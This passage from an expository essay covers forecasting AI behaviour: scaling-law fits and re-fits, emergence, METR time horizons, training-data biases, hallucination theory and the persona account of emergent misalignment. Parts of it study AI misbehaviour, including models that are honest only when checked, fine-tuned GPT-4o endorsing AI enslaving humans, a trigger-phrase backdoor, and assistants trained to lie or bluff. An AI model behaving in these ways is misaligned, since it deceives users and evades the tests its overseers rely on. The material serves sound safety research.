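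*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains why this might matter for safety. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. The paper concludes that standard testing cannot give adequate assurance about widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. Arvan starts from a similar premise and calls the search for alignment a fool's errand, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose to study how structure in the data produces structure in the network.

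In principle, singular learning theory could predict which of two such networks training will tend to produce. Suppose that "tell the truth" and "tell the truth whenever somebody might check" fit the training data equally well. Their losses cancel, so a Bayesian learner's odds depend mainly on the difference between their coefficients. If one function's coefficient is lower by 1, the odds in favour of that function after a million examples are roughly a million to one, ignoring constant factors. To use this, researchers would have to estimate both coefficients in a real network, and the honest function might have the higher one. They would also need grounds for treating gradient descent as Bayesian, because it follows a single path from a single starting point and can settle in a solution to which a Bayesian learner would give very little weight.

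## Extrapolating from small models to large ones

To decide how to spend a training budget, developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to the largest model they can afford. They can do this without a theory that derives the curve's exponents from first principles, but the forecast holds only if the trend continues beyond the largest model in the fit. The only direct way to check that is to train a larger model.

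### The loss formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. L is the loss on predicting the next token. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so an average loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14 per cent.

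E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict a text from what came before. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on limited text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by about 21 per cent, and doubling the text cuts the third by about 18 per cent.

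For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 is about 2,520. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/4,870 + 410.7/2,520 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

These are the dimensions of Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on at least four times as much text, would make better use of the same computation. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks. It had more than four times as many parameters as any model in the fit, so the prediction was an extrapolation that could have failed.

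An earlier extrapolation failed. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted a scaling law which recommended that developers with ten times as much computation train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. They attribute much of the difference to the learning rate, which developers normally lower towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, before the rate had fallen, which made short training look less effective than it was. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis and lists GPT-3 among the models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The fault was in an auxiliary assumption about how to run the experiments, and developers built several very large models before anyone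 found it.

### What the re-fit changed

The 2022 formula had a fault too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted it in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), using 240 of the data points, which they recovered from the colours of a published chart. The original constants fitted these points poorly for two reasons. The 2022 paper had rounded an exponent of 0.2849 to 0.28, and the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, as one of that paper's lead authors later confirmed. The early stop also made the error bars too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that error bars that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

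| | Original constants | Re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a perfect predictor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term at 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| Data term at 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss for that model | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss at 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens | 1.80 | 1.88 |

The two versions' predictions differ by less than 2 per cent for Chinchilla, but by much more for models trained with more computation. With about 200 times Chinchilla's computation, the original constants predict a loss of 1.80, which is lower than any model could reach under the re-fitted constants, however large.

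The original and re-fitted constants also imply different ways to divide a fixed amount of training computation between N and D. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the loss is lowest when a small percentage increase in N would reduce it as much as the same increase in D. That happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. For Chinchilla, the re-fitted constants make both sides about 0.028, so the model was well balanced at 20 tokens per parameter. The original constants give 0.028 for N and 0.046 for D, which implies that Chinchilla needed more text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the optimum under those constants is about 70 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues relied instead on two other methods, which agreed with the figure of 20, when they trained Chinchilla.

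A good fit to existing runs is therefore weak evidence about larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this on the original data. The formula described the whole dataset well. But when the experimenters fitted it only to the runs with less computation and used it to predict the runs with more, its predictions got worse as the gap in computation grew.

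### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a classic example of extrapolation, in which engineers predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. They fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the training computation and L is the loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run, and it was highly accurate.

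The engineers also forecast how well a model would write programs. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is how often its program works. They found that the average of −log(pass rate) falls roughly as a power law, αC^(−k), as training computation C grows. For example, a small model with an average of 2 has a typical pass rate of 14 per cent. If k is 0.1, a thousand times more computation halves the average to 1 and raises the typical pass rate to 37 per cent.

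OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

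These predictions were made in advance and across a wide gap in scale, which makes them much better evidence than a curve drawn afterwards. However, OpenAI published a chart for only one of the six groups and withheld the model's size and computation, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise. The method also worked only for problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The engineers were therefore forecasting how often GPT-4 would solve problems that much smaller models already solved occasionally.

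The report also describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which performance falls as models get larger, which McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inverse Scaling*. The model reads several accounts of bets and has to judge whether taking the last one was the right decision. In all the worked examples the good bets won and the bad ones lost, so judging by the odds gives the same answers as judging by the result, but in the last case the two methods give different answers. For example, someone might accept a 90 per cent chance of losing £100 for a 10 per cent chance of winning £5, and happen to win. The right answer is that this was a bad decision.

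Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction, and other tasks showed similar reversals. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the eleven prize-winning tasks fell with scale and then rose again for sufficiently large models. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite reversal on a task that tests whether a model ignores instructions planted in its input. Performance improved with scale at first and then got worse, which is more worrying for anyone relying on tests of small models.

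### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

The loss can fall smoothly as models grow, while an ability seems to appear suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and conclude that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of short arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

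Another of their examples shows how a flat trend can mislead experts. In the Word in Context test, a model must classify a word as having the same or different meanings in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different design. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of the same general design.

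In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. They argue in their abstract, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), that discontinuous metrics create apparent jumps, while continuous metrics show smooth, predictable improvement in the same outputs. For example, suppose the right answer is ten tokens long, the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right, and errors are independent. If p is the accuracy per token, the chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰.

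| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

If an answer counts as correct only when all ten of its tokens are right, improving per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the score from about 35 per cent to 90 per cent, while a model at 0.50 looks as though it can't do the task at all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which a score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale but the benchmark reports only whether it has reached a pass mark. The reported result then jumps from 0 to 1 without any sudden change in the model.

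Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved in small models whose accuracy was still close to chance. But they also pointed out that abrupt improvements occur on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to produce a long string perfectly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports this second point. It scored two multiple-choice exams by the probability the model gave to the right option and by another continuous measure. Both scores still began to improve only once the training loss had dropped below a certain threshold.

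Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), they depend on the probability that a model places on wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30. If it splits the rest evenly among three wrong answers, the right answer is the most probable and the model scores a point. If it instead gives one wrong answer 0.40, it scores nothing, even though the loss on the right answer is the same.

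Chance in training also makes forecasting harder. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random numbers used to set up and run their training. When tested on adding numbers longer than those in their training examples, the models fell into a better and a worse cluster, even on a continuous metric. For abilities like this, forecasters can at most estimate the probability that a single expensive run will end up in the better cluster.

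Many of the published jumps in ability do result from the choice of metric, but knowing this is of limited help to a forecaster. The forecaster has to choose a continuous measure before the large model exists, and so must already know which ability to look for. In practice, it may also matter only whether the whole answer is correct. A bank account number with one wrong digit is useless, so customers would notice a sudden change when a system began getting all the digits right.

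A forecaster who knows which ability to look for can sometimes predict when it will appear, even while small models still perform at chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a method in which researchers give these small models extra training on the task and use the results to estimate when larger models will manage it without that training. The paper tests the method on four standard benchmarks with models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers already knew when the ability had appeared in each case, so they could check the estimates.

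### How often task performance can be predicted

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common smooth trends are, using 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On 18 of them (39 per cent), performance improved along a simple curve as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was too noisy, showed no trend, or jumped.

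Small changes in the experiment could alter the result. To compare models trained on different texts, researchers need to measure each model's loss on the same sample. For one test of conversational question answering, changing that sample from web pages to computer code reversed which training text seemed better. Results on a test of common-sense questions followed a clean trend in one study but went up and down in another, which had a different set-up, including a different number of answer choices.

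The 39 per cent figure probably understates what can be predicted. It includes only tasks that follow one family of curves, so a task with a regular S-shaped trend counts as a failure. Lourie and colleagues also found that one apparently trendless task showed a trend once the models covered a wider range of losses. They present their result as an assessment of current practice and say better techniques may improve on it.

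Several later methods do better. The usual approach, which *Signal and Noise* (2025) follows, is to predict the loss on the task and then convert it into accuracy. Errors can grow in the conversion. If a ten-token answer has a loss of 0.10 per token, the chance of getting every token right is e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. If the loss turns out to be 0.12, the chance is 30 per cent, so an error of 0.02 in the loss becomes one of 7 percentage points in accuracy.

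Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the intermediate step and fit a power law directly to the logarithm of accuracy, keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. In tests on models of up to 17 billion parameters, they found that this extrapolated better than the two-step method. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds prompt length to the formula and reports that its fits hold on models not used in the fitting, across a thousandfold range of training computation.

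*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the clearest published error figure. It replaces the single formula with a neural network, trained on the records of publicly available models to continue a series of accuracy scores. On 66 tasks the network's average error was 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for the standard S-shaped curves, and it also worked for families of models that were not in its training data. That error is small enough to be useful for planning a training run. But nobody has explained how the forecasting network works, so its success on past models is the only reason to trust it on future ones.

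None of this covers the abilities people most want to forecast. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that nobody had tried earlier methods on graduate-level science questions or olympiad programming. It does include these tasks, but it aims to rank models, which is easier than predicting their scores.

### Extrapolating over time

Forecasts about future AI more often extend a trend over time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled people on most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out one type of file from four file names, took seconds. One of the longest, making a program for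 testing trading strategies run much faster, took people about eight hours.

They then ran each AI model on the tasks and fitted

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. With h = 60 minutes, β = 1 and natural logarithms, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter than those at 50 per cent.

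The trend comes from a second fit, a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons plotted against release date. The horizon doubled every 207 days (95 per cent interval 166 to 240 days), rising from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Extending the line gave a forecast that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

That date depends heavily on where the line starts. METR (2026) published new estimates in January from a larger set of 228 tasks. By those estimates, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Five more doublings would bring the horizon to about a month.

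| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Time from Claude Opus 4.5 to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 2.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 1.2 years |

In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting error, which changed these values somewhat. Kwa and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that o3 was above the long-run line and that progress might have sped up, so the faster trend was not identified entirely after the fact. But the later windows contain few models, and the estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With the original tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89.

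Kwa and colleagues checked whether the trend was peculiar to their tasks. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those that are novel or set in a changing environment, but improved at a similar rate on them. The absolute task lengths are much less certain than the trend. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, so the length assigned to a task depends heavily on who does it.

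Calendar time is also a different kind of variable from model size. A scaling law compares models that developers trained in the same way, whereas METR's trend line covers seven years in which methods, spending and hardware changed. It is a trend in Popper's sense, because it depends on conditions that may not last. On the web page where it updates its results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it fits an exponential curve because nothing in the data suggests a slowdown. It adds that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. Past horizons are therefore little help in distinguishing steady growth from growth that will level off in a few years.

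By 2026 the measure had reached its limit. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 already ran from 170 to 729 minutes. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described the enlarged set of tasks as "now nearly saturated". When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The trend could therefore have steepened or levelled off beyond that point without the measurements showing it.

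### Behaviour with no curve to extend

Extrapolation is a fair way to test whether the trend in an existing measure will continue. Suppose a critic holds that larger models will stop improving at predicting text, while a developer extrapolates a curve and forecasts a loss of 1.88 for the next model. The finished model's loss will be evidence for one view over the other. Forecasts of pass rates or time horizons can be tested in the same way, provided that the measure still works at the new level.

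A behaviour that small models never show gives forecasters no trend to extrapolate. Suppose a certain kind of deception occurs once in a billion opportunities in one generation of models, and becomes ten times more common in each later generation. Testers who give each generation 1,000 opportunities have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such deception in the first six generations, yet by the tenth it occurs at every opportunity. Six clean results therefore barely distinguish this case from one in which the true rate is zero and stays there.

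Testers could do better by measuring the probability a model assigns to a deceptive answer, instead of waiting for it to give one. This could reveal a rising trend years before the first incident. OpenAI did roughly the same thing when it tracked small pass rates on programming problems. But someone has to specify the deceptive answer first, and the loss doesn't indicate which answers to check.

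## Predicting behaviour from the training data and task

A forecaster can extrapolate a trend only for a behaviour that somebody has thought to measure. One way to decide what to measure is to ask what problem training made the system solve, then work out what a good solution would do well and badly. Biologists reason like this about animals. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later, while scrub jays rely much less on stored food. A biologist would therefore expect nutcrackers to have better spatial memories than scrub jays, and experimenters found that they do.

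Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that predicting behaviour from the training data and task is a suitable strategy for language models, because developers wrote the training objective and so understand it much better than they understand the trained network.

### Why a text predictor should struggle with improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues applied this reasoning to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to favour probable text even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

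The derivation uses Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output given an input is in effect looking for the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as text. Only one message fits a given ciphertext, so for a perfect decoder the first factor is zero for every other message and the second makes no difference. But a trained network rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, so the second factor can determine its answer.

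Suppose the hidden message is "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" From what it has learned of the cipher, the network might treat the coded letters as 50 times more likely if the word is "owl" than if it is "own". If "own" is 1,000 times more common in that position, the network favours "own" by 20 to 1. If it learned the cipher well enough to raise the first ratio to 100,000, it would favour "owl" by 100 to 1. The bias should therefore stop mattering only when a model has learned the task almost perfectly.

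GPT-4 did decode this message with "own". McCoy and colleagues made a set of similar messages by changing one word of an ordinary sentence to an unlikely word with nearly the same spelling. Both models decoded these messages as the ordinary sentence more often than as the correct one. This is better evidence than a low score alone, because the derivation predicts the specific wrong answer.

The main experiments compared ordinary news sentences with scrambled versions of them. In the counting task, the probable answer was a number that people write often. The counting figures below come from Ku and colleagues' account of the same work.

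| Task given to GPT-4 | Accuracy, probable answer | Accuracy, improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a 13-place shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Count letters (30 against 29) | 97% | 17% |

McCoy and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 counts less accurately for rarer numbers only because they tend to be larger. They compared its accuracy with each number's size and with its frequency in a sample of web text. For counting letters, the rank correlation was 0.88 with frequency and 0.76 with size. They also compared numbers at least twice as common as a close neighbour with those neighbours. Accuracy was much higher for the common numbers, although the average size was the same.

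They also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones. Alphabetical order appears in the web sample about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80 per cent of the time in alphabetical order and 32 per cent in reverse. Writers mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, at 82 and 80 per cent. This suggests that the gap for words came from the rarity of the task rather than from a general difficulty with doing things backwards.

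A third prediction, that rare inputs would reduce accuracy but by less than rare outputs, had mixed results. When the models counted common and rare items, they did slightly better on the rare ones in two of the four comparisons. The effect was large where a model could know the answer only from its training data. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99 per cent of the most-mentioned public figures in the test and 23 per cent of the least-mentioned.

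### The same tests on a reasoning model

According to the theory, these errors come from training on next-word prediction, so a different kind of training might remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step before answering. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4, but the gap between its accuracy on the most and least probable answers was no narrower.

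At first, o1 scored close to 100 per cent on both the common and rare versions of many tasks, so rarity appeared to have almost no effect. The effect returned when the experimenters made the tasks harder, for instance by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i". It also appeared in the number of tokens o1 produced while working. o1 scored 100 per cent when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent when using the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second task.

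*Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites earlier work in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, like GPT-4, did well on the cipher shifts that people commonly use and worse on the rest. The paper's own method, which gives the model a written strategy for the task, helped most on the less common shifts. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes how to isolate the bias by asking a model to decode random letters. Because the letters hide no message, no shift is more plausible than another, and any steady preference among the 26 must come from the model.

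Developers have replaced GPT-4 and o1, and anyone who read the 2023 percentages as limits would have been wrong within a year. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models cannot do them. That claim still held after the training method changed. Researchers can use it to decide where to look for errors, but not to predict how many a future model will make.

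### Why confident errors are predictable

In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from China, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that we should expect such errors from any model fitted to a large body of text, even if the text contains no mistakes.

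Their proof connects generating statements to judging them. Take a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors. Use the model as a judge by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

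|V| is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the training text gives them. When both corrections are small, the model must generate errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements in the mixture.

The judge can go wrong by accepting errors or by rejecting truths. If it accepts a tenth of all the errors, they make up more than a tenth of what the model generates, because each has a probability above 1/|E|. If it rejects truths that account for a tenth of the training text, and δ is small, the model also gives about a tenth of its probability to rejected statements. Almost all of that tenth goes to errors, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E| and errors vastly outnumber truths. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes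 up only half of the mixture.

A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the judge is wrong 10 per cent of the time and δ is 0.02, the model must err at least 17.7 per cent of the time. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong.

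The proof applies to any network design, provided δ is small. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its output does not resemble the training text, so its δ is large and the bound does not rule it out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which proved an earlier version, notes that developers reduce false statements in later stages of training, with some loss of calibration. The inequality therefore describes a base model, which has only been trained to predict text, and does not set a minimum error rate for a finished assistant.

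Kalai and colleagues attribute assistants' continued bluffing to how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores better than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would score better only above 75 per cent confidence. The argument implies a conditional forecast that developers can check: models optimised for tests with such a penalty will bluff less.

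*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that this account gives two causes without separating them by experiment: the model cannot retrieve the fact, and it is rewarded for answering anyway. The paper compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally ignorant in both cases, but the honest answers would differ.

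*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) explains the errors much as McCoy and colleagues did. In its analysis, a pairing frequent in the training text can override the prompt, so a model may answer a common question instead of the unusual one it was asked.

### Learning many characters and selecting one

Some writers have used the training task to predict something closer to personality than the mistakes discussed so far. Internet text comes from many kinds of author, so a model has to infer what sort of person is writing or speaking to predict how a passage will continue. Jacob Andreas and a pseudonymous writer called janus developed this idea separately in 2022. Janus called the models simulators because they can continue a text in the manner of almost any character.

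Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the most explicit version, though they say the ideas are not original to them. In their account, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate a large range of characters, or personas, drawn from real people, fiction and descriptions of AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

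One proposed rule for predicting generalisation is that training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give the example's response to its input. The reasoning resembles a Bayesian update. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model is fine-tuned on code with security flaws that the user did not ask for, and that a careful assistant would write such a flaw 1 per cent of the time, a careless programmer 30 per cent and a malicious one 90 per cent.

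| Character | Probability at the start | After one flawed answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 97% | 39% | 1% |
| Careless programmer | 2% | 24% | 18% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 36% | 81% |

A malicious character would presumably also behave badly outside programming, so the model should start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. If the user had asked for flawed code, all three characters would supply it about equally often, so their probabilities would hardly change and the model should behave as it did before.

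This result depends on the assumed probabilities. If careless programmers wrote flaws as often as malicious ones, the careless character would stay twice as probable as the malicious one however many examples the model saw, and training would produce a sloppy assistant with no ill will. The theory can't supply these probabilities, because they depend on which kinds of people write flawed code in the training text and on how the network represents them.

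### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers contained the claim that AI should enslave humans, and others contained violent advice.

The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions that the experimenters had fixed beforehand, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent. The lower rate is the better guide to the model's general behaviour, because the experimenters chose the eight questions partly for the striking answers they produced. The open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B showed the effect more weakly.

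The controls matter more than the headline rate. Models fine-tuned on secure answers to similar requests did not become misaligned. Neither did models fine-tuned on flawed code that the user had requested, for example to teach a computer security class. So neither fine-tuning on code nor flawed code alone can explain the effect. In another version, the training data contained flawed code only when the request included a trigger phrase. That model was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have missed the misalignment.

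The effect appears in several models. Evans, in *Emergent Misalignment*, a later talk with the same title as the paper he co-wrote, reported that it was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and persisted in reasoning models. He also reported it in models that had not yet been trained on human preferences. This counts against the theory that fine-tuning merely weakens earlier safety training, because those models had not had any.

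It is less certain how common the effect is. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small Qwen model fine-tuned on several harmless datasets also counted as misaligned under the usual scoring method. The paper argues that this method overstates the rate because it counts kinds of answer that do not show broad misalignment.

### Whether the theory predicted the finding

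Before releasing the paper, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours that the respondents did not know the team had found anything and did not expect the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a paper on follow-up experiments, says the surveyed experts found the result highly unexpected. The survey was small, but researchers' expectations are rarely recorded before they see a result.

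Evans also said that he knew of no theoretical model or conceptual argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation. The simulator account had been in print for more than two years by then, so somebody could have derived the result from it, but apparently nobody did. Marks and colleagues published their rule a year after the experiment and present it as an explanation of the finding. The theory also fits the controls, which several rival explanations do not. This is some evidence for the theory, but much weaker evidence than an advance prediction would have been.

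Later experiments are a fairer test of the rule. In 2025, researchers used it to prevent the effect, with a method called inoculation prompting. They kept the flawed answers but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for them, and the models did not become broadly misaligned. This was not very surprising, because Betley and colleagues' classroom control had already suggested it.

A model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the late nineteenth century. On the persona account, a speaker who uses such names probably lives in the nineteenth century, and the model takes on the rest of that speaker's beliefs. The view that bad training data simply spreads badness gives no reason to expect this result, since old bird names aren't bad.

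The account also implies that stories and articles about AI should shape the Assistant, because the model learns in later training that the Assistant is an AI and draws on pretraining text about AIs. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which assistants behaved worse when more of the pretraining text described AI systems behaving badly, and better when more of it described them behaving well. Anyone who believed that later training alone determines an assistant's character would have predicted little difference.

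Researchers have also looked for the characters inside the network. In 2025 Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger with emergent misalignment and that also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding the pattern increased the bad behaviour, and removing the pattern suppressed it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict how the damage varies from question to question. They recorded a model's internal activity on each test question before any narrow fine-tuning, and found that they could use these recordings to predict the alignment scores afterwards. They call some related correlations only potential signals, but a developer could make the recordings before deciding whether to fine-tune, which brings this method closer to a usable forecast than a rule that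 gives only the direction of change.

Marks and colleagues offer at least one further prediction that developers could test with few resources. A company that wants its assistant to keep its instructions private can train it to say either that it has no such instructions or that it cannot discuss them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so the rule implies that training on it will make the assistant more willing to lie about other things.

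The persona account's weakness is that its defenders can easily explain away counterexamples. Models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and one Claude model answered "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, then corrected itself. People don't usually talk like that. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the network's limited ability to portray a sensible character. That is plausible for arithmetic, but the same reply could excuse almost any odd behaviour unless researchers measure the ability separately. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete the account is, including whether a model could have goals that belong to no character, which bears on the later dispute over "alien" drives.

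### Predicting outputs from individual training examples

Data attribution methods estimate how a trained model's output would change if developers added or removed particular pieces of training data, rather than relying on a general account of the training text. Developers could measure the effect of removing documents by retraining the model without them, but repeating this for millions of documents would take far too much compute.

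In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted an older statistical tool, the influence function, to avoid the retraining. To first order, removing an example moves the parameters by

H⁻¹ × g,

where g is the slope of the loss on that example and H is the curvature of the total loss. An example matters a great deal if it pulls hard on the parameters and the other data do little to hold them in place.

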